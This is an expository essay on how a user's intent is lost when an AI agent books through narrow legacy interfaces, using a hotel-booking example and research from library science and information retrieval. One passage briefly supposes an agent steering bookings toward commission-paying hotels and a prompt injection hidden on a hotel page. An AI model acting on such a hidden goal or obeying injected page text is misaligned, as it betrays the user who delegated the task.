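# Preserving a user's intent when an AI agent must act through narrow legacy interfaces

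## What a user hands over and what an interface accepts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software through which it can act: search a database, fill in a web form, send an email, pay for something. People give such agents tasks in ordinary language, often at some length. The websites and services where the agent has to carry out those tasks mostly accept far less, perhaps a few search words or a choice from a menu, because their designers had human visitors or programmers in mind. Part of what the user wanted can disappear between the two, even when the agent has understood the request. Take a user who writes this:

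> Please book a hotel in Leeds for my mother, three nights from Tuesday 9 March. She'll be coming out of St James's Hospital after a knee operation and has check-ups there all week, so the hotel needs to be close by. She can't manage stairs, so there can't be any steps between the street and her bed. She sleeps badly and needs somewhere quiet. The surgeon may keep her in longer, so I have to be able to cancel and get the money back. I can pay at most £120 a night.

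The search form on a typical booking site has fields for a city, two dates, a price range and a number of stars, and a tick box marked "accessible". Checkout adds a short notes field, which the hotel may not read. The agent can enter the city, dates and price directly, but it can only enter "close to the hospital" as "Leeds". The form has no field for quiet or refunds. The agent can put the request for quiet in the notes, but by then it has already chosen the hotel.

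The user here is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The mother is not, although she will face the stairs if the booking goes wrong. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate these two roles because people can bear the consequences of an agent's work without having delegated anything to it.

The instruction is what the user told the agent, in this case the six sentences above. The intent is what the user wants from the task, including unstated requirements and priorities. This user would surely turn down a room where the only way to wash is to climb into a bath, but did not mention baths. The user also did not rank the requirements, so if no quiet room near the hospital costs £120 or less, the instruction doesn't settle whether the agent should give up the quiet, the distance or the budget.

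Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes finer distinctions among the things an agent might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. Gabriel calls the difference between the first two the "instruction-intention gap". The bath falls under informed preferences, since the user would object to it once somebody pointed it out. Gabriel also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions are parts of plans that people leave incomplete and fill in later. So on some points the user has no settled intent for the agent to discover.

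Inferring more than a person's words convey is also risky. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, an October 2026 post about the published rules for its models, OpenAI wrote that models need to understand intentions and values as well as specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. An agent would be making such a decision if it booked a convalescent home at £200 a night because it thought a knee patient would be better off there.

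The booking form is a narrow interface: a channel that accepts only short text, listed options or fixed parameters, and that somebody built for people or developers before agents used it. A call is one input the agent sends through such a channel. It may be a search query, a submitted form or a request to an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program asks another for data or an action). For the hotel, a call might look like this:

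```
city: Leeds
check_in: 2027-03-09
check_out: 2027-03-12
price_max: 120
accessible: true
```

An API usually comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of which parameters it accepts and which values are legal. In a hotel schema, `price_max` would take a whole number and `accessible` would take true or false. A controlled vocabulary is the fixed list of terms an interface accepts. If the site's list of amenities contains "accessible" and "lift" but not "step-free", an agent that sends "step-free" may get an error, no hotels, or a list of hotels that hasn't been filtered by that term.

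Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, find a similar trade-off in the formal languages that let users specify goals for planning software. Those languages are precise but can express less than ordinary speech, which is ambiguous. An agent filling in a booking form has to turn a rich but vague request into exact entries that express less.

Search results can be measured by precision, the share of returned items that are wanted, and recall, the share of wanted items that are returned. In an invented example, 12 hotels in Leeds would suit the mother. A search on city, dates and price returns 40 hotels, 8 of them suitable, so precision is 20% and recall is 67%. Ticking the "accessible" box cuts the results to 10, of which 5 are suitable. Precision rises to 50%, but recall falls to 42% because some hotels with level access never registered as accessible.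 Low recall can matter even though the user needs only one room, because the three suitable hotels that dropped out may include the only quiet one.

### From the request to the call

Zhu and Cai represent an agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input text, holds the tool schemas and passwords, and determines what happens after a failure.

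The harness gives the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model chooses a next step, here a hotel search, and writes text that names a tool and gives a value for each parameter. The harness can check that text against the schema before sending it to the site as a call. The site returns a list of hotels, which the harness adds to the model's text. The model then chooses another step, such as a new search, a closer look at one hotel, or a booking. This repeats until the model or the harness ends it.

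The user's intent is most at risk when the model turns words into parameter values. A schema check afterwards tests only their form. Zhu and Cai point out that arguments can be valid and still mean the wrong thing, and that a call can succeed technically but go against a preference the user never stated. The call above would pass any schema check, but the hotel it leads to may have a level lobby and a bedroom up half a flight of stairs. Common standards for connecting agents to tools do not solve this problem. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which gives agents a description of what a service offers. Zhu and Cai examined this protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard for exchanges between agents, and found that neither establishes that a "completed" task matches what the delegator wanted.

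Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, put the loop into symbols for agents that work on websites. At step $t$ the agent issues an action $a_t$, such as a click or some typed text, according to a policy

$$\pi(a_t \mid i, o_t, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, the last two terms are its earlier actions and observations, and $i$ is the task. A reward function then scores whether the final state satisfies $i$. Lù and colleagues call $i$ the "natural language intent", and their example is a request to find all white shoes in size 10 and add them to a wishlist. By the definitions above that is an instruction. Whatever the user left out of $i$ appears nowhere in the formula. It can affect the agent's actions only so far as the model already knows what people in that position tend to want, and a score that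 looks only at $i$ will not register its absence.

### Why agents still work through pages and APIs

The two main ways for an agent to use an online service are browsers and web APIs. Lù and colleagues argue that neither suits agents, because browsers are made for human users and web APIs for developers. An agent that works from screenshots cannot see the options inside a closed drop-down menu. An agent that reads the page's underlying code can see them, but the code also contains a lot of clutter. The code of a single page can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), so at the 2025 price of $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task could cost about $40.

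APIs are tidier than web pages, but they usually offer a much narrower range of actions. Many lack simple actions such as sorting a list of products, and their owners may refuse requests that come too often. When the API can't do what the agent needs, the agent goes back to the page. Developers could add the missing actions, but Lù and colleagues expect this to take substantial rewriting that benefits only agents. They would rather see new interfaces designed for agents.

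Zhu and Cai give a more practical reason why the page persists. Many important applications have an incomplete API, or one that outsiders cannot reach, and an agent that can use a mouse and keyboard can operate old and proprietary software without anyone's cooperation. However, a click carries less explicit meaning than a typed parameter, since its effect depends on layout, timing and hidden state. Zhu and Cai recommend structured calls where they are adequate and the screen elsewhere. For the hotel, the agent could search through the API and then open the hotel's own page to look for a photograph of the entrance.

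### The same wrong hotel for other reasons

Suppose the mother arrives and finds six steps up to the front door. The agent may have had a goal of its own, for instance because its training rewarded bookings at hotels that pay commission. It may have lacked skill and overlooked a line about the steps on the hotel's page. Somebody may have attacked it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions on that page for any visiting agent to book there. The remaining possibility is that the agent wanted what the user wanted, made no mistake and was not attacked, but the interface offered only one box to tick.

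Existing lists of AI risks have no obvious place for that last case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about severe harms, describes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user sets out to do harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In mistakes, the system does not realise that harm will follow, and in structural risks, no single agent is at fault. Mistakes are the closest match, but an agent filling in the hotel form may know that "accessible" does not guarantee a level entrance and send the call anyway because it has nothing better to send. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps.

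According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently changed the list in its Model Spec, which used to include misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The list now covers manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions. Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals and execution errors separate. The hotel example is a good argument for doing so, because improving a model's motives and improving its execution are different repairs, though neither would add a field for steps to the booking form.

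It is harder to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked skill or because its interface was too narrow. Zhu and Cai report that the best agent in the original study of WebArena, a test on working copies of websites, completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for humans. They also report that a later OpenAI agent reached 58.1%. Those scores are old, but the improvement between the two agents shows how quickly failures of skill can shrink. A more resourceful agent might also phone the hotel to ask about the steps, bypassing the form. Yet the interface also has its own effect. Zhu and Cai cite work on coding agents in which redesigning the commands changed performance with the same model.

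An agent that wants exactly what its user wants can therefore still lose the intent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a hired manager tends to serve the manager's own interests. It argues that an artificial agent has no such interests but still diverges from what the principal wants, for three reasons. The principal cannot write the objective down completely, so an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. The agent also acts on information the principal never sees, such as a vendor's page, and the principal sees the outcome but not the steps that led to it. The claim that an artificial agent has no interests of its own is too simple for AI in general, since training can leave a system pursuing something other than what its developers meant. But even if the claim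 is entirely true in the hotel example, the six steps remain.

### Why no instruction is complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that the user could have avoided the trouble by writing a better message. Nobody manages to write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for each one takes more effort than it is worth. Some conditions, such as "quiet", are hard to describe clearly or prove. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, as the user does until the surgeon decides. Even a contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Human agreements still work because law and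 custom supply the missing terms. A person whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, but a robot with the same terms as its reward will not. The paper is about reward functions, the scores by which developers train such systems, but a user's message has the same gaps for much the same reasons.

Language models have since become good at supplying missing terms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article on using them to interpret contracts, compares contracts to radio signals with enough redundancy that a listener can rebuild what was lost, and finds that the models are superb at this rebuilding. The user's message is redundant in the same way. The knee operation, the trouble with stairs and the demand for no steps all point to the same need, so a model that missed one could recover it from the other two. The call to the booking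 site has almost no redundancy, and nothing in `accessible: true` shows whether the difficulty is a knee or, say, poor hearing.

Even if the agent fills every gap in the message sensibly, it may still have to fit the result into five fields. What is lost, and how much of the loss is due to the interface rather than the agent? Intent can be lost in what the user says, in what the interface can express, in the agent's choice of call, and in what the interface does with that call. Delegation fidelity, the degree to which what the agent did matches what the user meant to authorise, is hard to score when the only written record of that meaning is an incomplete message. Asking the user can help, but the user delegated the booking in order to stop thinking about it, so the agent has to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

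## How people turn a need into a query

Decades before AI agents existed, librarians received requests that left out part of what the reader needed. Readers had to turn a need into words that a card catalogue or index could match, and many did so before telling the librarian what they needed. Researchers have studied this since the 1960s, first in libraries and later among people who typed commands and searches into computers.

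### Taylor's four levels

Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels of a question. The visceral need is the actual need before anyone has expressed it, and may be only a vague dissatisfaction. The conscious need is the person's mental description of it, which is probably ambiguous and rambling. The formalised need is a rational statement in concrete terms. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the system, recast to suit what the files can deliver.

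In the hotel example, the visceral need is the user's unease that their mother will be unsteady on her feet in a strange city. The conscious need is what the user thinks before typing: somewhere near, somewhere she can manage, not too expensive, and what if they keep her in? The formalised need is the six-sentence message, and the compromised need is the call with five fields. Each step loses part of the need. The user may be worried about their mother being alone at night, for example, but the message doesn't mention it. A friend who heard that worry might have suggested a hotel with a night porter.

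Library users tended to arrive with the compromised version. Taylor wrote that unless they knew the librarian well, they opened with a precise request and sometimes named the publication they thought they needed. A skilled librarian worked back with them to the formalised need, or even the conscious one, and built a search from there. An agent's user can stop at the formalised need, because the agent accepts ordinary language and does the compromising itself. But years of using search boxes may have taught people to compromise anyway. A user who writes "accessible hotel Leeds under £120" has compromised the question unnecessarily, and the agent isn't told about the knee problem behind the word "accessible".

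These levels are a way of thinking about questions, not an experimental result. Taylor cites earlier writing for them, including a 1961 paper by James Perry, and calls them convenient points along a continuum.

### What people cannot specify

People do not always have a complete need in mind that a patient interviewer could uncover. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argued that in general people cannot specify what they need to know. A person in an "anomalous state of knowledge" (ASK) recognises that they know too little to solve a problem, but can't say exactly what would fill the gap.

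The search systems of the time used what Belkin and colleagues called best match, treating the request as a description of the ideal document and returning whatever resembled it most. This works well only if the user states every relevant aspect of the problem. A document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from something the user does not know, but best match assumes that they are the same kind of text.

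They proposed having users describe their problem instead of the information that would solve it. In a design study, they interviewed people about their problems and used a computer to turn the statements into networks of associated words. From these networks, they judged that best-match searching would be "intuitively appropriate" for only two of 35 people. They did not compare search results, so the figure is weak evidence of how often best match fails.

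The user booking the hotel is less lost than this, because they know the dates, the hospital and the budget. They are less likely to know what somebody needs in the first week after a knee operation. If they have never looked after such a patient, they may not think of a shower without a rim or a chair high enough to get out of. When the user describes the problem as "a knee operation", an agent can work out some requirements that the user could not have listed. But the agent has to enter these as specifications, such as "no steps", and the booking form accepts only a few kinds.

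### Choosing the word

A person who knows exactly what they want may still have to guess the system's word for it. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term for the same thing was below 0.20.

The Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983) describes the experiments at length. In one, students looked at a text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for a typist. There were 25 types of correction, combining five operations (insert, delete, move, change and transpose) with five units of text, from blanks to paragraphs. Two students used the same main verb for the same correction with a probability of 0.08. Each type came up twice, and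 the same student repeated their own verb with a probability of only 0.34. In the other experiments, 337 students described common objects, 30 homemakers sorted items from a swap-and-sale noticeboard into categories, and 24 cooks, from novices to cookery teachers, chose index words for 188 recipes.

The researchers then used these data to simulate different designs. If a designer gave each item one distinct name by intuition, a user's word found the right item 7% to 13% of the time. Choosing the names from the data raised this only to between 11% and 22%. Storing every word that anyone had used, and offering three guesses at what a user's word meant, worked much better. It succeeded 27% of the time for recipes and 80% for the noticeboard items.

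The hotel user has this difficulty with "step-free" and "accessible". An agent can get round part of it by trying "level access", "no stairs" and "wheelchair" in turn, but people can also use the same word to mean different things. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports, from the same line of research, that in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time. A hotel that describes itself as accessible may mean that it has a hearing loop at reception. For the agent, such a match can be worse than an empty list, which at least shows that something went wrong.

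### Controls that don't match the goal

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes a broader version of this mismatch, which also arises when people don't have to choose words. People think about their goals in different terms from those of a machine's controls, and Norman called the distance from the goals to the controls the gulf of execution. In a bath with separate hot and cold taps, the bather cares about the total flow and the temperature, but the taps control the flow of hot water, $h$, and of cold water, $c$. The total flow is $h + c$, and the temperature depends on the ratio of $h$ to $c$. To make the water hotter at the same total flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once. A mixer tap removes this difficulty because one movement changes the flow and another changes the temperature.

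The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine shows and what the person wants to know. Norman's refrigerator, for example, had two dials that affected each other and an instruction to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle. By then the owner had probably forgotten which dial had caused which change.

An agent crosses the gulf of execution on the user's behalf. With the taps, skill is enough to get any mixture the plumbing allows, but no combination of fields on the hotel form means "quiet". The form's gulf of evaluation is at least as bad as the refrigerator's, because unless the agent checks some other way, nobody finds out about the steps until the mother reaches the front door on 9 March.

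Norman also remarked that the language a system requires comes to influence how its user thinks. Brennan's experiments found a similar effect on word choice. Students typed questions about a small database to what they believed was a computer, and the replies sometimes used a different word from theirs, such as "school" where the student had typed "college". Although the system had clearly understood them, the students adopted its word 37% of the time. When it asked whether by "college" they meant "school", they later used its word 94% of the time. A user who keeps reading "accessible" in an agent's messages may also start to write "accessible", so that the exact wording about the street and the bed is lost from the conversation.

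### Needs that change during the search

Bates (1989), in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, argued that in many real searches, the user's need changes along the way. In the standard model of the time, a search consisted of one need, one query and one set of results. Some experimental systems improved the query by asking which results the user liked, but they still treated the need as fixed. Bates pointed out that a participant who changed the question after reading some results would have violated the design of the experiment.

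Outside the laboratory, people start with one aspect of a topic or a single reference, read it, and change their idea of what they are looking for. They collect useful items a few at a time along the way, which Bates called berrypicking. They also switch between methods, such as following footnotes, looking along the shelf next to a book they liked, or going through several years of one journal. In a survey Bates cites, more than 87% of social science faculty said they got journal references only occasionally, rarely or never from abstracting journals, the printed forerunners of searchable databases. Most of this evidence comes from academic work, and Bates only suggested that the pattern extends to other searches.

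People may change what they ask for as they look through results. A user searching for a hotel for their mother might look through 40 listings, come across a serviced flat with a lift and a kitchen, and realise that she won't want to walk to a restaurant every evening. "Hotel" was then the wrong request. If an agent does the searching, the user never sees the flat, so nothing prompts them to change the request.

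### The librarian and the hired searcher

The closest human precedent for the agent is somebody who searched on another person's behalf. Taylor taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians in specialist libraries, where many of the clients were engineers and scientists with demanding questions. In the reference interview, the conversation before a search, these librarians tried to establish five things:

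- what the subject was and where it ended
- why the person wanted the information
- who the person was and what they already knew
- how the request related to the way the library had organised its files
- what kind of answer the person would accept

Taylor considered the purpose "probably the most critical" of these, and most of the librarians felt strongly that a search could fail without it. People who can't define what they want can usually discuss why they want it, and the reason may narrow the subject or change the request. One person asked only whether a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and was working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. In the hotel example, the purpose relates to the user's knee operation. An agent that knows about the operation can tell which kind of "accessible" matters, and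 could better judge a hotel with one low step and a handrail, a case the user never considered.

Sometimes the person at the desk could not explain the purpose either. Taylor describes a competent researcher whom a vice president had sent to the library as a "messenger". The librarian had to make educated guesses and bring the vice president into the conversation without embarrassing the messenger. The hotel user is a principal, not a messenger, but also lacks some of the relevant knowledge, because only the mother knows whether she can manage a bath or which noises wake her.

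Taylor also distinguished commands from questions. Someone giving a command has already decided which item will satisfy the need, and the transaction ends on delivery. A question describes an area of doubt and stays open to negotiation. "Please book a hotel" is partly a question, even though it looks like a command, because the user has not yet ranked quiet, distance and budget.

Interviews show what librarians believed they did, but by the late 1980s researchers were recording them at work. At the time, professional searchers operated commercial databases for clients. Spink and Saracevic (1997), in *Interaction in Information Retrieval*, analysed videotapes and computer logs from 40 sessions at Rutgers University. Each client, a faculty member or doctoral student, brought one real question and wrote it on a form. One of four experienced searchers then talked with the client for 13 minutes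 on average and searched for another 56 minutes with the client present. Spink and Saracevic traced each of the 593 search terms to where it first came up.

| Where the term first came up | Share of terms |
|---|---|
| The client's written question | 38% |
| The client, in conversation | 23% |
| A database's thesaurus (its list of approved terms) | 19% |
| Relevant items the search had already found | 11% |
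| The searcher | 9% |

The written requests lacked 62% of the search terms, and only three of the 40 searches relied on the written question alone. Still, the clients' written words were the most productive source, supplying 38% of all terms but 49% of those that retrieved anything the client judged relevant. The counting rule slightly favours the clients, since a word on the form counted as theirs even if the thesaurus also contained it. Because every client had a searcher, Spink and Saracevic could not say how much worse the searches would have gone without one. They also cite an earlier experiment in which five professionals chose terms for the same questions with an average overlap of 27%, so expertise evidently did not lead to one correct query.

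Spink, Goodrum and Robins counted the questions searchers asked in the same 40 sessions. They found 1,557, an average of 39 per session, and 58.6% of them came during the search. Half were about search terms and strategy. The next largest group was about whether the results were relevant, as in "do you think will be useful?" Few were about the client's knowledge of the field or earlier searching. The researchers concluded that the recordings did not support the idea that searchers try to build a picture of the client's background and goals.

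That is hard to reconcile with what Taylor's librarians said. The settings differed, and the Rutgers clients had already described their questions in writing. Spink and colleagues had no separate category for questions about purpose, and they mention a study in which clients often volunteered information about their work. The recordings are the better evidence of how often searchers ask why, and searchers seem to ask less often than they say, but the recordings do not show that searchers could do without the answer.

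### Where an agent differs from a librarian

An agent can run hundreds of queries in the time a Rutgers searcher spent on one session. This makes the vocabulary problem much less serious wherever a site accepts free text. Brennan reports that even 20 synonyms for a command gave only about an 80% chance of a match. An agent can try 20 versions of every request, which no searcher would want to type with a client waiting. More queries don't help when the form has no field for the requirement, or when the word matches but means something else.

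Taylor's librarians had the advantage of knowing the person. They knew which clients were thorough and which would settle for less, and they noticed who looked ill at ease at the desk. One complained that having the question in writing "doesn't help one bit", because writing gives no feedback. An AI agent often has only writing to go on. If it keeps notes from earlier conversations, it may know that the user's mother is hard of hearing, but it can't notice a hesitation before "£120" from which a travel agent would infer that the budget could stretch. It could ask, but hardly 39 times, and whether even one question is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be.

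The finding that people's needs change during a search also applies when an agent does the searching. At Rutgers, the client watched the results come in and could say that they now wanted something else, but an agent reads the results without the user. It can revise its query repeatedly, but it cannot know that seeing a kitchen would have changed the user's mind. The nearest substitute is for the agent to report what it found, including options that don't fit the request.

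The two jobs also differ in who makes the final selection. The Rutgers searches retrieved 6,225 items, and the clients judged 2,660 of them irrelevant. Because the clients made the final selection, the irrelevant items only took them some time to read. An agent that books a room makes the selection itself and delivers one item. The user can still check it, but Taylor's interviews give little reason to expect that. One librarian, whose company expected its chemists and engineers to weigh conflicting measurements themselves, guessed that 1% of them did so. Many of the others took the first number on the pile.

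## Four places where intent is lost

If intent is lost at any of four points between the user's wish and the booking, the mother could face six steps at the front door. The four losses need different fixes, so each needs its own name.

Elicitation loss is the part of the intent that never reached the agent because the user did not say it, such as the objection to a bath. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models the user as having an intent $\mathcal{I}_t$ at turn $t$ of a conversation, while the agent observes only $o_t = (u_t, h_{t-1})$, the latest message and the conversation before it. The subscript on $\mathcal{I}_t$ allows for the changes of mind that Bates described.

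Expressive loss is the part of the instruction that no call to the interface can state. Translation loss is the gap between the call the agent chose and the best call the interface allowed. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) makes a similar distinction for human users, between whether a person can say what they want in an interface's language at all and whether they can say it concisely or need a complicated construction. Practice makes the construction easier, but the paper argues that it does not shorten the distance between the intention and the language. The missing field for "quiet" causes expressive loss. If the form has a "ground floor" box and the agent misses it, the result is translation loss. A semantic downgrade, in which the agent weakens its own request to fit the documented vocabulary, is also translation loss if a better call was available.

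Execution loss is the gap between what the call specified and what the interface did. In a silent drop, for example, the site ignores `accessible: true` and returns a plausible list with no error. Software can also alter the call before it reaches its destination. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 commands that coding agents sent to their computers' operating systems during ordinary work. Each command passed through several layers of software, and any layer could alter it. In one typical change, a layer strips out quotation marks, so `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. The command tool in Anthropic's Claude Code altered 12.0% of commands that contained code, special characters or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time.

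### A model with sets

Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible outcomes, here all the hotels where the mother could end up, and let $A$ be the subset the user would accept. A call $c$ selects a subset $S(c)$, such as every hotel in Leeds at £120 or less. Only some calls are legal, so the interface offers only a certain family of subsets:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{S(c) : c \text{ is a legal call}\}$$

If $A$ is in $\mathcal{F}$, a single call can state the request perfectly. If not, every call either includes some unsuitable hotels or leaves out some suitable ones. Which call is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. With a cost $a$ for each unsuitable hotel included and a cost $b$ for each suitable one missed, the loss from a call is

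$$L(c) = a\,|S(c) \setminus A| + b\,|A \setminus S(c)|$$

where the bars count the hotels in each set. Expressive loss is the lowest $L$ that any legal call achieves. Translation loss is the $L$ of the call the agent made, minus that minimum.

This assumes that the agent knows $A$ and that the site carries out the call as written. When the user leaves something out, the agent aims at the set of hotels that satisfy the instruction, and elicitation loss is the mismatch between that set and $A$. Execution loss is the mismatch between $S(c)$ and the set the site acts on.

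The numbers below are invented and replace the earlier ones. The site has a price filter and a keyword box. Sixty hotels pass the price filter, and 12 of them meet all of the user's needs.

| Call | Hotels returned | Suitable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price filter only | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Price filter and the word "quiet" | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The price filter alone returns 48 unsuitable hotels and misses no suitable ones, for a loss of $48a$. Adding "quiet" returns 10 unsuitable hotels and misses 7 suitable ones, for a loss of $10a + 7b$. The wider search is better whenever missing a suitable hotel is more than about 5.4 times as bad as looking at an unsuitable one, which is usually the case for an agent that reads a listing in seconds. If $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, the loss is 48 for the price filter and 80 for the narrower search. For an agent that typed "quiet",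 48 of that 80 is expressive loss, which no single call could have avoided, and the other 32 is translation loss, which the agent could have avoided by using the price filter alone.

Someone reading the listings by hand might reasonably weigh missed results against irrelevant ones differently. Chang and García-Molina's *Approximate query mapping* (2001) allows for this in its method for translating a database query into the terms of another source. The method measures closeness by combining precision and recall, and the user can adjust that measure. In the paper's example, a query for scores above 8 translates exactly to "rating above 0.8" at one site, but the closest match at another is "grade A".

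Expressive loss can arise even when the form has a field for everything that matters. Suppose a site has tick boxes for "ground floor" and "lift", and all its hotels have level entrances. The mother can reach her bed if her room is on the ground floor or the hotel has a lift. No single call selects exactly those rooms, because ticking either box excludes some she could use, and ticking neither includes some she can't reach.

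The same pattern appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by scoring its behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treated a task as a set of acceptable policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each state. They showed that sometimes no reward can make exactly those policies optimal if it may depend only on the current step. In one of their examples, three policies are acceptable and one is not, and any reward that makes the three optimal makes the bad one optimal too. The booking agent's problem is easier to solve, because the agent can make two calls, each with a different box ticked, and merge the two lists.

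### The argument that intent must be lost

There is a general argument that no agent, however skilled, can get a detailed request through a narrow interface intact. It has four premises:

1. The site receives nothing about the user except the call.
2. The agent makes the call out of the request, so the call contains no information about the user's wishes that the request lacked.
3. There are more requests that deserve different answers than there are legal calls, so some of those requests must produce the same call.
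4. The site's response to the call settles the outcome.

Some users with different needs therefore get the same outcome, which is wrong for at least one of them. If a guest with poor hearing has the same dates and budget as the knee patient, the agent makes the same call for both, so the site can't give them different lists.

The second premise is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing a message cannot add information about its subject. A photocopy of a letter may be as informative as the letter but never more so. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, applied it to AI agents that pass messages to one another. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message made from that context, then

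$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They also showed that the lowest error rate achievable from $C$ is never higher than the lowest achievable from $M$. Anyone who has the full context could write the message themselves and then do whatever its recipient would have done.

But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it doesn't prove that anything has been lost. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a result that measures the loss as how much the full record would still reveal about the right answer to someone who had already read the message. If the message includes everything that bears on the answer, the loss is zero. For example, a user who wants a particular hotel on a particular night loses nothing in a form with fields for hotel and date. The argument therefore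 depends on the third premise, which holds only when different requests result in the same form entries.

A message can contain all the information a decision requires and still be unusable to its recipient, a distinction made in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026). For example, a site that doesn't recognise "step-free" can't use the term, however well it describes the user's need.

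### The agent still holds the request

The fourth premise is false when the agent is only searching. The site returns a list, and the agent chooses from it using the user's whole message, so the outcome depends on the message as well as the call. The call doesn't need to mention the knee because the site only has to supply facts about hotels, which a crude call can fetch.

Database researchers built on this idea in the 1990s. In *Boolean query mapping across heterogeneous information sources*, Chang, Garcia-Molina and Paepcke (1996) let people write one detailed query, translated it into a broader query that each source could handle, and then filtered out the extra results. *Mind Your Vocabulary* describes how to minimize the extra results by finding the smallest selectable set that contains everything matching the original query. In the invented example, the agent can fetch all 60 hotels,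 read their pages and discard 48. Its final list has a precision and recall of 1, although no call could have returned that list.

An agent can also combine calls to get past a limit on results. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web*, studied search forms that return at most $k$ records per query. When a query matches more than that, their method splits it, for instance into two price ranges, and keeps splitting until each part is within the limit. With $k = 1000$, about 200 queries retrieved all 69,768 cars in a dataset taken from Yahoo! Autos. Any method would have needed at least 70. If a hotel site returned only 20 results per search, the agent could recover the 60 hotels by searching in narrow price bands.

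Fetching more information can reduce an agent's risk of error in a way that thinking harder about what it already has cannot. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, write a planner's risk of a wrong decision as $V(H) + e(H)$, where $H$ is the information it holds, $V(H)$ is the lowest risk achievable with that information, and $e(H)$ is the extra risk from using it badly. Rereading a hotel listing that says "accessible" can reduce only $e(H)$, while opening the hotel's own page, which has a photograph of the entrance, can also reduce $V(H)$.

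This shows that an agent can recover the loss, but not that it will. *LifePlanner* (2026), a test in which agents make plans from social media data about places, found that agents knew how to call their tools but often wrote imprecise queries. Even when they had the relevant evidence, they often failed to produce a plan that met every constraint. An agent may also fail to use a request well even though it is somewhere in a long record. On a bookkeeping task, Anchan and Sen compared one agent that kept its whole record with a series of fresh agents that passed on short summaries. The series did better at all three lengths tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), even though each summary could lose information. An agent that has read 60 hotel pages may do better if it rereads the user's six sentences before it chooses.

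### When the reply fails

An agent can filter hotels by an attribute only if that attribute affects something the agent can observe. Suppose one hotel has a level entrance and another has six steps, but both appear in the same lists whatever the agent enters, and their pages match in every respect relevant to the request. No combination of calls will show the agent which hotel has the steps. If a site has a "lift" filter, however, the agent can use it to find out which hotels have a lift, even if their pages don't mention one.

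Information in an awkward form is a smaller problem than missing information. Hutchins and colleagues describe an operator who wants to control how fast a water tank fills but has a gauge that shows only the current level. The operator can work out the rate by reading the gauge repeatedly. Similarly, an agent can estimate a hotel's noise from a street map and guests' complaints. But if nobody has recorded whether the hotel has steps, the agent has to go outside the interface, perhaps by phoning the hotel.

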